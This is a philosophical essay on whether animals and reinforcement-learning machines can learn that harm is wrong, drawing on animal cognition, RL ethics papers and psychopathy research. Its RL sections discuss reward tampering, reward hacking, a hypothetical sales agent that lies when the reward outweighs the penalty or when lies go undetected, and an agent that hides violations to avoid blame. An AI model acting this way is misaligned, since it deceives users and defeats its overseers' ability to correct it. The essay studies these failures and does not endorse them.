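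Delon argues that Rowlands faces a dilemma. If he accepts that some animals are moral agents as well as moral subjects, then they are more responsible than many of their defenders suppose. If he continues to deny that they are agents, then "acting for a moral reason" must mean less than it seemed to, and animals are less moral than those defenders suppose.

Rowlands points out that courts once tried and executed animals, and assumes that few people want to return to this. But one can judge that Duane did wrong without wanting to prosecute him, just as one can think a stranger is treating his brother badly without having any business intervening. Rowlands also cites the two ten-year-old boys who murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993. Even if the boys were too young to be responsible, he says, their motives were plainly evil. Delon replies that a court did hold them responsible.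 He adds that judging children's motives helps them grow into responsible people, which gives adults a special reason to judge them that doesn't apply to animals.

Rowlands has a better answer in his account of agency. As Delon reports it, a being is more of an agent the better it understands what it is doing, the likely consequences and how to evaluate them. Rowlands thinks animals understand so little of this that it would be misleading to call them agents. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing animals with people who act from habit. Much human moral behaviour is as automatic as an animal's, but people are still responsible for it because they can deliberately intervene. A man who notices that he always interrupts his colleagues can decide to stop and work at it. Animals can also break off a habitual act, but in Musschenga's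 view they can't do so deliberately.

Someone who accepts this can consistently say that responsibility requires reflection but moral motives don't. This position would avoid the dilemma, which Delon himself says depends on quality-of-will accounts being plausible. But Rowlands would have to argue against those accounts, and he hasn't done so.

Delon himself leans towards a milder kind of responsibility. An owner can regard a dog as brave or vicious, and so treat its behaviour as a reflection of its character, without demanding that it answer for what it did. He favours this view partly because blame could harm animals. He cites a finding by Jared Piazza and colleagues that people grant less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, and he worries about how people would treat wolves and coyotes if they came to see these animals as immoral. This is a good reason to be careful about blaming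 animals, but it doesn't show whether they deserve blame.

### The materials of morality

Charles Darwin, the British philosopher Mary Midgley and Frans de Waal take the middle position that animals have the materials of morality but not morality itself. Darwin saw much continuity between human morality and the social instincts of other primates. Midgley, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, suggests that animals' sympathies may be "the raw material of the moral life", which intelligence, and especially speech, must organize. De Waal compares empathy to a Russian doll. The innermost layer is the tendency to catch another's feelings. The next is concern, as when one chimpanzee consoles another, and the outermost is the ability to take another's point of view and give the help that is needed. According to Musschenga, de Waal and Jessica Flack thought that human morality also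 required people to internalize rules more deeply and to debate them.

The dispute with Rowlands can seem to be only about words, since both sides agree that some animals feel concern for others and that none debate ethics. In *Two Perspectives on Animal Morality* (Willows and Baynes-Rock 2018), a theologian and an anthropologist planned to write a joint answer but each wrote half. They discuss a mouse that brought food and water to an exhausted companion when both were trapped. Willows thinks people may approve of the mouse, but not morally, because morality depends on reason. Baynes-Rock thinks that relationships between people and other creatures can create a shared understanding of obligations that is characteristically moral. Willows attributes much of the disagreement to definitions, since philosophers and theologians tend to link morality with reason, while anthropologists tend to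 link it with social norms.

Rowlands and de Waal disagree about more than a definition, however. Rowlands thinks that Grace's concern could be a moral reason as it is, whereas de Waal thinks that moral emotions need some detachment from one's own situation. Their views on learning that an act is wrong are closer than they seem, because Rowlands doesn't require moral subjects to judge acts at all.

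### A sense of how things are done

The philosopher Kristin Andrews uses the term "naïve normativity" for the simplest kind of judgment that an animal might make about how others behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her four conditions. The animal must be able to identify agents, tell members of its own group from outsiders, learn the group's traditions from others, and sense whether others are behaving appropriately by those traditions. Andrews thinks there is good evidence that many animals meet the first three conditions. She describes the sense of appropriateness as a feeling, with the animal reacting negatively when others break with tradition or positively when they keep to it. An animal could do this without being able to state a rule or examine its own motives.

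Most of the difficulty lies in this last condition, because unexpected behaviour can upset an animal without seeming improper to it. A dog that barks at a postman in a strange hat doesn't necessarily think the postman is breaking a rule. Traditions can also be arbitrary. The females in one group of zoo chimpanzees walk with their arms crossed, which makes walking less efficient. Of two newcomers to the group, the one who copied the walk seemed better integrated afterwards. A chimpanzee who disapproved of uncrossed arms would meet Andrews's conditions, but her standard would be more like etiquette than a rule against hurting others.

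Andrews and Rowlands are therefore describing different abilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an animal could respond to moral reasons without being sensitive to norms. Grace might care about Eleanor's pain with no idea that anybody ought to relieve it, while the chimpanzee might care how everybody walks and not mind who gets hurt. The three- and four-year-olds in the research Dahl reviews seem to combine both kinds of concern in their view of the rule against harm.

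### From bad situations to wrong acts

In *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) tries to explain moral agency using abilities that many animals may have. She treats moral agency as a matter of degree and separates it from responsibility. She argues that an animal that comes to feel another's distress has access to the badness of suffering. If it can also recognize that someone is causing the suffering on purpose, it has access to what makes the act wrong. This recognition would distinguish an attack from an accident that causes the same injury, such as a falling branch. She also argues that animals that form relationships come to expect others not to hurt them intentionally, and that they express this expectation in anger.

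This is closer to wrongness than anything in Rowlands's account, because it concerns what someone does and not only how bad a situation is. A dog watching a vet set another dog's broken leg may feel as much distress as if a bully were twisting the leg. If it could tell that the bully wants to cause pain and the vet doesn't, it would have noticed a morally important difference. But noticing the facts that make an act wrong isn't the same as learning that it is wrong. Huck understood what slavery would mean for Jim far better than any dog could, yet he concluded that helping Jim was wrong.

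People often know things without being able to explain how. An experienced nurse may believe that a patient is getting worse before she can point to any symptom, and her reliability seems to be enough to make this belief knowledge. But Grace's reliability can't give her knowledge that Eleanor's suffering is bad if she doesn't believe that it is. As Delon notes, an animal on Rowlands's account need not have any belief about what is good or bad, because its emotion merely tracks the moral claim.

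Grace also need not have learned anything, since Rowlands's conditions would allow the mechanism behind her distress to be entirely innate. To learn that an act is wrong, she would have to discover that something she used to do hurts others, and come to treat it as something that no one should do. According to Delon, Rowlands holds that only moral agents understand that acts are right or wrong, so he can accept that his moral subjects haven't learned this. An animal that also had the sense of appropriateness that Andrews describes might come closer to learning it. It could object when one member of its group hurt another, even if it was in no danger itself, and do so because of the victim's pain. Researchers have looked for animals that punish offenders on behalf of others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence so far as mixed at best.

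## Whether a reward signal can represent wrongness to a machine

Grace's distress was at least about Eleanor, whereas a reinforcement learning program starts with no feelings about anybody. It adjusts its behaviour to raise a number called the reward. Its designers decide what raises and lowers the reward, and some of them hope to choose this well enough that the program learns right from wrong.

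### Ethics as a hidden score

In 2004, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined a moral agent as anything whose acts "can cause moral good or evil", whether or not it is responsible for them. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, quote this definition and recommend treating it as a stipulation. They point out that even a crude machine can hurt people, so designers should care how it behaves. But by this definition, a delivery robot that knocks over pedestrians is a moral agent even if it can't tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. The definition leaves open whether the robot could learn that knocking people over is wrong.

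*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats ethics as something a machine could discover. It assumes that one true ethical utility function scores every act in every situation, and that the machine can't observe this function directly. The machine starts with some beliefs about the function and revises them by asking people, watching them or receiving their feedback, while trying to score as highly as it can.

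Their simplest example, Cake or Death, comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine assigns equal probability to baking people cakes being ethical and to killing them being ethical. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which of the two is ethical. The machine gets a reward of 1 for baking if baking is ethical and 3 for killing if killing is ethical. If it chooses the wrong act, the reward is zero. Asking carries no penalty, and the companion is always right.

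| Policy | Return if baking is ethical | Return if killing is ethical | Expected return at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking first has the highest expected return, which Abel and colleagues regard as the sensible result. Their machine doesn't need a complete list of moral rules in advance, because it has an incentive to get the information it lacks. Armstrong had shown that a machine might avoid asking if it judged its plans by its present mixture of beliefs, since the answer would change its goal. But in Abel and colleagues' version the hidden function never changes, so an answer can only help the machine score well.

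They give a similar reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that a clever enough machine would tamper with its own reward signal. They say this is a danger if the machine's goal is to receive high numbers. A machine that knows its reward function can instead use it to evaluate what it does, and would then gain nothing by forging a number. The same difference matters for wrongness. If a lie is bad only because a low number follows, the lie would no longer be bad once someone disconnected the wire that carries the number.

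Still, a machine that couldn't ask would kill three people at even odds, because the expected reward is 1.5 for killing and 0.5 for baking a cake. It would kill whenever it thought there was more than a one in four chance that killing was ethical, because killing people wrongly earns 0, the same as baking a cake when it should have killed. A penalty of more than 2 for wrongful killing would give baking the higher expected reward at even odds. But to set that penalty, the designers would already have to know that killing someone wrongly is much worse than wrongly baking a cake, which is the sort of thing the machine was supposed to discover.

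Asking improves the expected return by 0.5, so if the penalty for asking were larger than that, the machine would kill without asking. Abel and colleagues see an advantage in a machine that avoids heavily penalized investigations, since it wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. But it would avoid them only if it initially believed they were likely enough to be very bad.

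### What a number can stand for

Knoks and Slavkovik approve of one feature of this approach, that the hidden function supplies a definite moral standard by which the machine's acts can be right or wrong. But in one of the two possible worlds, that standard makes killing three people the right thing to do. They also point out that maximizing an expected score is different from acting morally. Asking first is a good bet given the machine's beliefs, but that doesn't make it the right act.

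Their more general argument starts from how moral words work. "Good" and "bad" come in degrees, with a neutral point between them, whereas an act is either wrong or not. Rewards resemble goodness and badness because they come in degrees and can be zero. One can explain why murder seems more wrong than a fib by saying that it is a more serious wrong, just as it is a more serious crime than shoplifting, although both are against the law. A penalty can record how serious an act is, but it doesn't separate wrong acts from permissible ones.

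Designers can add a line between right and wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest that an act is right, by the standard of a moral reward function, if it belongs to the policy that collects the most moral reward in the long run. On this proposal, the reward represents wrongness only together with the instruction to maximize it. But everything short of the best then counts as wrong. If visiting a sick friend is worth 10 and phoning her is worth 9, phoning is wrong. Some utilitarians accept this, but most people think that one can do less than the best without doing wrong. Drawing the line at zero reward doesn't work either, because a doctor who had to choose between two painful treatments would do wrong whichever she chose.

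A single number can also rate an act as good or bad in only one respect. Knoks and Slavkovik use the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. She should save the child, but the promise still counts for something, which is why she ought to apologize to her friend afterwards. If saving the child adds 100 and breaking the promise subtracts 10, the total is 90. A slightly less valuable rescue that broke no promise would also total 90, so a machine could not tell from the total whether it owed anyone an apology.

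Giving the machine several reward functions, one for each value, partly solves this. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have built such agents, which satisfy the most important value first, then the next, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik think this is closer to how moral reasons work, but they object that the order never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to have dinner, but a promise to testify in court may matter more than a child's wish to go swimming, so no fixed ranking of promises and children's welfare would be right in both cases.

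Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that self-interest and morality need separate standards. Textbooks often describe a program as maximizing its own reward, as if the reward were its self-interest. What is best for someone can be morally wrong, so a designer who wants the program to be moral needs a second function that contains only moral considerations. They argue that Noothigattu and colleagues did not make this separation when they taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although the game gives 200 points for eating a frightened one. The program learned a second set of rewards from demonstrations of the desired play. But those rewards combined the ordinary aims of the game with the intended moral penalties, so a low learned reward could mean that the program had eaten a ghost or that it had played badly.

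### A penalty is a price

Adding a penalty to an ordinary reward creates the same confusion. Suppose a sales program earns 12 for a sale that it can make only by lying, and nothing if it tells the truth. With a penalty of 10 for lying, a lie is worth 2, so the program lies. Raising the penalty to 15 makes the lie worth −3, so the program tells the truth, but it lies again for a sale worth 16, because that lie is worth 1. If its developers catch only half of its lies, the average penalty falls to 7.5, and the program lies for any sale worth more than that. It treats the penalty as a deduction from the reward, much as parents can treat a fine for collecting a child late as a charge for extra care.

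Weighing a lie against other things isn't wrong in itself. Most people think it is right to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. But in the sales program, oddly, a large enough commission justifies a lie just as well as saving a life does, because both are only points. An honest saleswoman may want the commission badly and still not count it as a justification for lying. A program that has only the total can't distinguish between wanting the commission and being justified in lying for it.

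One way to keep other rewards from outweighing the penalty for wrongdoing is to make that penalty enormous. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to scoring how well agents respect a ranked list of moral norms. In one of its examples, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can leave it alone, divert it so that it kills three others, or push one person in front of it. Suppose the norm against harming anyone with one's own hands ranks above the norm of keeping deaths down. Each norm gets a score between 0 and 1, and the higher norm has a weight of 200, while the lower has a weight of 1. Diverting the trolley then gets the best score, and pushing the person scores far worse than doing nothing, even though pushing would save the most lives.

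Even with these weights, the penalty for violating the higher norm is very large but finite. The lower norm can add at most 1 to the weighted sum, so it can outweigh a loss of less than 0.005 on the higher one. For example, a plan that saved everybody but carried a one in a thousand chance of pushing someone would score higher than diverting the trolley, since it would lose 0.2 on the higher norm and gain 0.6 on the lower. This may be the right result, since a person who refused to run any risk of harming others could never drive a car. So the fault in the sales program isn't just that its penalty is finite.

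Programmers can also set a limit on bad behaviour and have the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. If the limit is an average of two lies per thousand customers, the agent has an incentive to save its lies for when they earn the most reward. A limit of zero permits no lies, but it covers only acts that the programmers have defined as lies.

If each lie carries a penalty of 10, a program that minimizes its total penalty will also tell one lie today to avoid having to tell three next week. Someone who thinks lying is wrong may still refuse to tell today's lie, because the rule she accepts is that she must not lie, rather than that she should minimize the number of lies.

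### Learning what people value

Designers who don't trust themselves to set the penalties can try to have the machine work out what people care about, which researchers call value learning. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, place methods for building moral machines on a scale from handwritten rules to pure learning. Rules are easy to inspect but hard to write. For example, a law imagined by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, but harm is very hard to define for every situation. In one of his stories, a robot caught between two laws stays motionless while its human colleagues are in great danger.

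Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. If a gardener always walks round a flower bed, though walking across it would be quicker, a machine might infer that she values the flowers more than the time she would save. Her behaviour would also fit a dislike of mud, just as twenty punished thefts fit more than one rule about meat.

People can also compare a model's answers, as in the training Lambert describes. Tennant and colleagues note that such comparisons have made language models less abusive without anyone having to define every form of abuse. But someone might deliberately corrupt the data, or the system might learn to exploit a flaw in how it earns reward instead of doing what people wanted, which is called reward hacking.

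The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a machine whose only goal is to satisfy people's preferences. It starts out uncertain about those preferences and learns about them by watching what people do. Jacob Sparks explains in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that Russell wants to avoid the mistake of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Any fixed objective can go wrong in this way. For example, a machine whose only goal is to cure cancer might give people tumours to run more experiments.

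Uncertainty makes such a machine more cautious because asking can increase its expected return. In Cake or Death, the size of the increase depends on *p*, the machine's probability that killing is ethical. When *p* is more than a quarter, killing is the machine's best option without asking, and asking first adds 1 − *p* to the expected return. That is 0.5 at even odds but only 0.01 when the machine is 99% sure that killing is ethical, so it would then kill without asking if asking reduced its return by more than 0.01. According to Sparks, Russell admits that a machine that had watched people for long enough might become completely confident about what they want.

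### "Does it satisfy a preference?" and "Is it good?"

Sparks welcomes Russell's proposal as an improvement on fixed objectives, but he thinks it confuses what people want with what is right. People have wanted terrible things, and whole societies have preferred to keep some of their members subservient because of their race or sex. Russell answers that a wish to see others suffer conflicts with the victims' wishes, which count against it. Sparks replies that such a wish should count for nothing, even if everyone shares it. If a thousand spectators would each gain 1 unit from seeing a man humiliated and he would lose 500, a machine that added up preferences would have him humiliated because the total gain exceeds his loss.

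Sparks also holds, like Korsgaard, that moral judgment requires stepping back from one's motives, and he thinks a machine with a fixed goal can't do this. Russell's machine can be uncertain about what people want, but once that uncertainty is resolved, it has nothing left to question. A machine that predicts how much reward an act will bring isn't stepping back either, because it uses the prediction to pursue its goal, not to assess it. He suggests that a machine would need some lasting uncertainty about its goal, though he doesn't know what kind or how to make it last.

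Defenders of Russell can say that he was trying to build a safe machine rather than a wise one. A machine that judged its owners' wishes by its own standard might judge badly, and it would be harder to stop. This is a strong argument for building deferential machines, but defenders who make it concede that such a machine hasn't learned that anything is wrong.

The best reply to Sparks is to change what the machine is uncertain about. In the framework of Abel and colleagues, the hidden function scores what is ethical, which need not be what people want. A machine could treat people's preferences as evidence about what is good. It might then be certain that a crowd wants to see a man humiliated and still think it very unlikely that humiliating him is good. This machine could question any particular estimate of its goal. It could never judge its goals from a standpoint independent of all of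 them, but people can't do that either. A woman who asks whether revenge would be good has to rely on other things she values to answer.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* develops this idea for a machine that divides its confidence among several ethical theories. If the theories share a scale, the machine can weight each theory's rewards by its confidence in that theory and add them up, but often there is no obvious shared scale. Suppose a machine is 90% confident in a theory that assigns a lie a reward of −1 and 10% confident in one that assigns it −1,000. The second theory contributes −100 to the total and the first only −0.9, so a theory that the machine considers probably false largely determines its decisions.

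Even without this difficulty, the designers would have to decide what counts as evidence about ethics. In Cake or Death they stipulate that the companion is always right, so if the companion says that killing is ethical, the machine kills. A girl who believed her teacher about left-handed writing can later notice that writing left-handed doesn't hurt anyone and conclude that the teacher was wrong. A machine could do the same only if its design allowed facts about who gets hurt to count against what its companion said. Sparks himself says he sees no reason to think this is impossible. His objection therefore works against a machine that aims only to satisfy preferences, but it doesn't rule out every machine that learns from reward.

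### Corrections that come with reasons

A parent who says "Don't hit him, it hurts" gives a child a reason, which a penalty alone does not. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting a machine in the same way, by telling it what it should have done and why. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) builds and tests a version of this in a simulated world, where a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they may drown. The robot can also knock someone off the bridge by walking into them.

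The robot starts without any moral rules. If it carries on with its delivery while a man is drowning, a "moral judge", which could be a person but in the tests was another program, tells it that it should have rescued him because he was in the water. The robot then stores a default rule to rescue anyone who is in the water, which applies unless a higher-ranking rule overrides it. It can learn in the same way not to push anyone off the bridge. If someone is drowning and someone else is blocking the bridge, the robot may be unable to obey both rules. At first it chooses between them at random. If the judge says that it chose wrongly, from then on it ranks the rule it neglected above the one it followed.

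These rules limit what the robot can do before it considers its delivery. When the rule against pushing applies, the program removes any step that would knock someone off the bridge, and the robot chooses the most useful remaining step. When the rule about rescue applies, a separate rescue program takes over. The package's value can never justify pushing someone, a limit the sales program lacked. The robot can break the rule against pushing only when another moral rule outranks it.

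Dargasz tested the trained robot 1,000 times. It delivered the package every time and carried out the rescue in all 631 tests in which somebody ended up in the water. Its two duties conflicted in 44 tests, and it pushed someone off the bridge 44 times. The pushes are consistent with its training, because the judge had taught it to put rescues first.

A comparison agent that learned from a weighted sum of rewards instead waited for the bridge to clear and then rescued the drowning person. It could do this because people in the simulation drowned slowly enough. Dargasz argues that the agent had learned a peculiarity of the simulation, and that someone who didn't know how long the person had left could reasonably put the rescue first. This seems fair, but the agent that waited still did better in the simulation because it didn't have to push anybody.

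The two designs fail in different ways when circumstances change. Dargasz warns that an agent with weighted rewards might suddenly reverse its priorities when the chance of drowning at each step rises from 10% to 11%, simply because the sums change sign there. The reason-based robot avoids such reversals, but it also keeps its priorities when a change matters. With a 30% chance of drowning at each step, it still put rescues first, even though it failed to save the drowning person in most tests. A person might reasonably stop pushing people off a bridge for the sake of rescues that usually fail. Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed rankings of values applies here too.

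### Whether the robot follows its rules

The robot does more than conform to its rules. They are stored in a form that people can read, and they cause its behaviour by removing options, so deleting the rule against pushing would change what it does. The rules also survive some changes in the robot's surroundings. An agent with weighted rewards carried out all 877 rescues in one version of the simulation but only 61 out of 791 in another. The reason-based robot had to retrain its rescue program for the new version, but it didn't have to relearn that it should rescue people.

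Conditioning still determines much of what the rules mean in practice. The robot learns how to rescue people and avoid pushing them from rewards set by the designers, not the judge. The judge thought that not pushing people meant staying off the bridge while anyone was on it. The robot's training penalized it only for actual pushes, so it learned to walk onto the bridge and stop just short of the person. The judge and the robot applied the same rule, "do not push", differently, rather like Wittgenstein's teacher and the pupil who was told to keep adding 2 and wrote 1,004 after 1,000.

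Winch would probably have been more troubled by how little the robot contributes. It accepts every correction and never catches a lapse the judge has missed. If the judge told it to push people because they were on the bridge, it would learn that just as readily. The designers also supply the list of facts that can serve as reasons. A drowning dog isn't on the list, so the robot couldn't infer from the rule about people that it might have a reason to rescue a dog.

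Knoks and Slavkovik draw a distinction that applies to the robot. One can ask why it ought to have acted, and the answer is that someone was drowning. One can also ask why someone's drowning is a reason to act, and answering that takes a moral theory or at least some idea of what is bad about drowning. The robot's stored rules contain an answer to the first question but nothing relevant to the second. It follows rules in the limited sense that they guide what it does, but it has very little moral understanding. It resembles a small child who has accepted her mother's word that hitting is wrong, except that the child can go on to ask why.

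### Moral competence without moral agency

Asking whether such a robot is a moral agent invites a dispute about definitions. By the standard of Floridi and Sanders it obviously is, and by the standard of responsibility it obviously isn't. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, suggest leaving this question aside and asking which parts of moral competence a robot has. They list five:

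1. A system of norms.
2. A vocabulary for talking about them.
3. The ability to judge when someone has violated a norm and how much blame they deserve, perhaps with some feeling about it.
4. The ability to let norms guide its own decisions.
5. The ability to communicate about morality, for example by criticizing others and explaining itself.

A machine can have some of these abilities without the rest. Dargasz's robot has two norms that guide its decisions, but it can't judge anyone else. A language model has a large moral vocabulary and can discuss other people's conduct, but its own behaviour may not match its statements. Malle and Scheutz point out that people can also have some of these abilities without others. Young children often notice that someone is breaking a norm before they can reliably follow it themselves.

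The list also lets researchers test one ability at a time. Malle and Scheutz describe a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three-quarters of people think she did it intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears, but if they learn that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, it looks like an accident. A robot that judges blame well should draw the same distinction, whereas one that had only learned to give a low score to leaving shops with unpaid goods would treat the two cases alike.

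The main limitation of this approach is that it concerns what would persuade people that a robot is competent. Malle and Scheutz say they aren't trying to settle what true moral competence is. They argue, for instance, that few people would mind if a robot reliably spared others pain without feeling any itself. This leaves open whether the robot would know that causing pain is wrong. People can also be too easily persuaded, especially by a machine that talks well.

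Their account of blame better explains what a reward signal leaves out. Blame, they say, gives people reasons not to repeat a violation, so it can regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot can take it into account in later choices. A penalty minimally meets this condition, but a robot that registered blame only as a penalty could do just as well by hiding a violation as by not committing one. If it had stored the reason for the blame as a rule that limits its choices, the rule would still apply when nobody could find out.

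## Whether learning that harm is wrong requires feeling

Dargasz's robot learned to rescue people because they were in the water, although nothing had ever hurt or frightened it. Some philosophers would say this is why it understands so little. They hold that a being that can't suffer or care about anything can't understand why hurting is wrong, even if it accurately sorts harmful acts from harmless ones. If they are right, more corrections and better reasons would not help the robot understand. Others think that people happen to learn about harm through feelings, and that a being without them could learn the same thing another way.

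### Algorithms as moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel neither pleasure nor guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble zombies in some respects, since they help to decide who gets a job or goes to jail without feeling anything. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

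1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. To act for a moral reason, a being must care about something and understand what its acts do to others.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about anything or have this understanding.
4. Algorithms feel neither pleasure nor pain.
5. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Véliz imagines a zombie standing on a woman's foot. The woman asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the reason the woman gave. For a machine that feels nothing, she says, values are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. She follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally.

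Véliz says that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt some pain, though not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied 12 of them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). These people rated injuries as less painful than other people did when judging from a description, but recognized pain about as well as anyone else when they could see the injured person's face. They seem to understand that injuries hurt people, so Véliz's claim is plausible only if "pain" includes fear, grief and other kinds of misery, which they can feel. Nobody has found a person who has never felt anything unpleasant, so studies of people can't test the claim in that form.

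Véliz also argues that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because people can only program it. This fits her example of software that finds poor people who might enrol in expensive, nearly worthless colleges, but it fits language models less well. If a user mentions that a joke would humiliate a colleague, a model will often rewrite the joke or decline to tell it. Véliz could answer that the humiliation still doesn't matter to the model. But then her case would rest entirely on the model's lack of feeling, since its behaviour does change when someone gives it a reason.

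### Standing behind a judgement

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. With further treatment, his father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its suggestion and sleeps soundly that night.

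Sparrow thinks Adam has been shallow, although nobody would call a man shallow for using an app to work out his mortgage payments. Any competent person could calculate the payments for that man, but nobody else can make Adam's decision for him. If Adam comes to think he chose wrongly, he will be the one who feels remorse, and having taken the best advice available won't help him.

Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that the weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound when it comes from someone who has faced a similar choice, and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. A machine can't stand behind its words, because it hasn't lived a life that could show it knows what is at stake. It also can't make ethical decisions of its own, because a decision is an ethical one for somebody only if it would make sense for them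 to feel remorse about it. Sparrow thinks remorse makes sense only in a being whose life could be damaged by guilt, and whose face, voice and body allow others to tell real remorse from pretence.

He seems right that a person who knows cruelty is wrong also knows that it is something to be sorry for. His demand for an expressive body is harder to accept. Someone with a paralysed face can show remorse through years of making amends, and readers can find wisdom in a stranger's letters. A person can also know that an act is wrong without having the authority to speak about it. A sheltered young man may have nothing worth saying about torture, and his opinion would carry little weight with its victims, but he still knows that it is wrong.

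### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One is that machines can't exercise moral judgment because people can't reduce it to a complete list of rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) answers that this neglects machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples without anyone writing down the principles. This reply is stronger now that language models judge cases nobody wrote a rule for.

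The other objection doesn't depend on how well the machine judges. Even if its decisions were as good as a soldier's or better, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue, it could not make them for the right reasons:

1. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as a belief or a desire.
3. Machines can't have such attitudes.
4. Therefore a machine that kills in war can't do so for the right reasons.
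5. Therefore there is a moral objection to using such machines.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One enlists because he hates the enemy's race, but he shoots only people whom the laws of war allow him to shoot. The other is a sociopath who obeys the same laws but doesn't care who dies. Most people would be uneasy about a government that recruited an army of either kind. Purves and colleagues allow that a weapon that made far fewer mistakes might still be justified, so their conclusion is not an absolute ban.

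Critics have mostly focused on how much the objection should count. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a thoughtful soldier who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a weapon that does so 5% of the time, and asks whether anyone should prefer the soldier. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that soldiers sometimes kill for bad reasons, and argues that a weapon that can't is morally preferable to soldiers who will only probably act for good ones. Both are serious replies to a proposed ban, but someone could accept them and still believe that the weapon doesn't understand why killing a civilian is wrong.

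The sociopathic soldier matters more to the question of what a machine can know. Purves and colleagues assume that such a soldier can't appreciate moral reasons, though they acknowledge evidence that psychopaths recognize moral facts and are merely unmoved by them. Véliz similarly cites psychopaths as proof that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Both arguments therefore depend partly on what psychopaths understand.

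### How another's distress could teach a child

The British psychologist James Blair proposed in the 1990s that children learn harm is wrong because other people's distress is unpleasant in itself. Some animals break off an attack when their opponent shows signs of submission, and Blair suggested that people have a similar mechanism, which crying or a frightened face sets off.

The moral/conventional distinction is between acts that are wrong whatever anyone says and acts that are wrong only because of a rule. Blair thought children learn this distinction by seeing which acts distress others. Suppose a girl hits her brother and he cries. His crying makes her stop and feel bad, even if no adult is in the room. After this has happened several times, classical conditioning links the bad feeling with hitting, so that even thinking of hitting him becomes unpleasant. Talking in class makes nobody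 cry, so she learns that it is wrong only from teachers who forbid it.

The theory gives a definite form to the innate sympathy Quine allowed for. Other species may share this sympathy, since rats also seem to find other rats' distress unpleasant. The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that the theory explains why suffering seems bad, but not why hurting people seems wrong. Watching the victims of a landslide can be as distressing as watching the victims of a beating, but nobody thinks the landslide did wrong. A child therefore needs something besides the bad feeling, perhaps a rule against causing distress, to conclude that someone has acted wrongly.

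### What psychopathic offenders can tell apart

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure it in offenders with a checklist scored from an interview and the person's records. If Blair was right, people who don't find other people's distress unpleasant should see hitting the way they see talking in class, as something only a rule forbids.

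In 1995 Blair tested ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic patients in British high-security hospitals. He read them short stories about children who broke moral rules, for example by hitting another child, or conventional ones, for example by talking in class. He asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. The non-psychopathic patients distinguished the two kinds of rule, and the psychopathic patients mostly did not. Blair had predicted that the psychopathic patients would treat moral rules as conventional, but they said that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission, as if every rule were a moral one.

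Blair suspected that the psychopathic patients were trying to show the staff that they had reformed. He may well be right, which makes the result hard to interpret, because someone who calls everything wrong to make a good impression may still know the difference. The reasons the patients gave are more informative. The psychopathic patients were less likely than the others to say that an act was wrong because it hurt somebody.

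In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed the incentive to call every act wrong. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half were of the kind that people consider wrong even where no rule forbids them, and asked them to identify that half. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although some components of the score did, and so did IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

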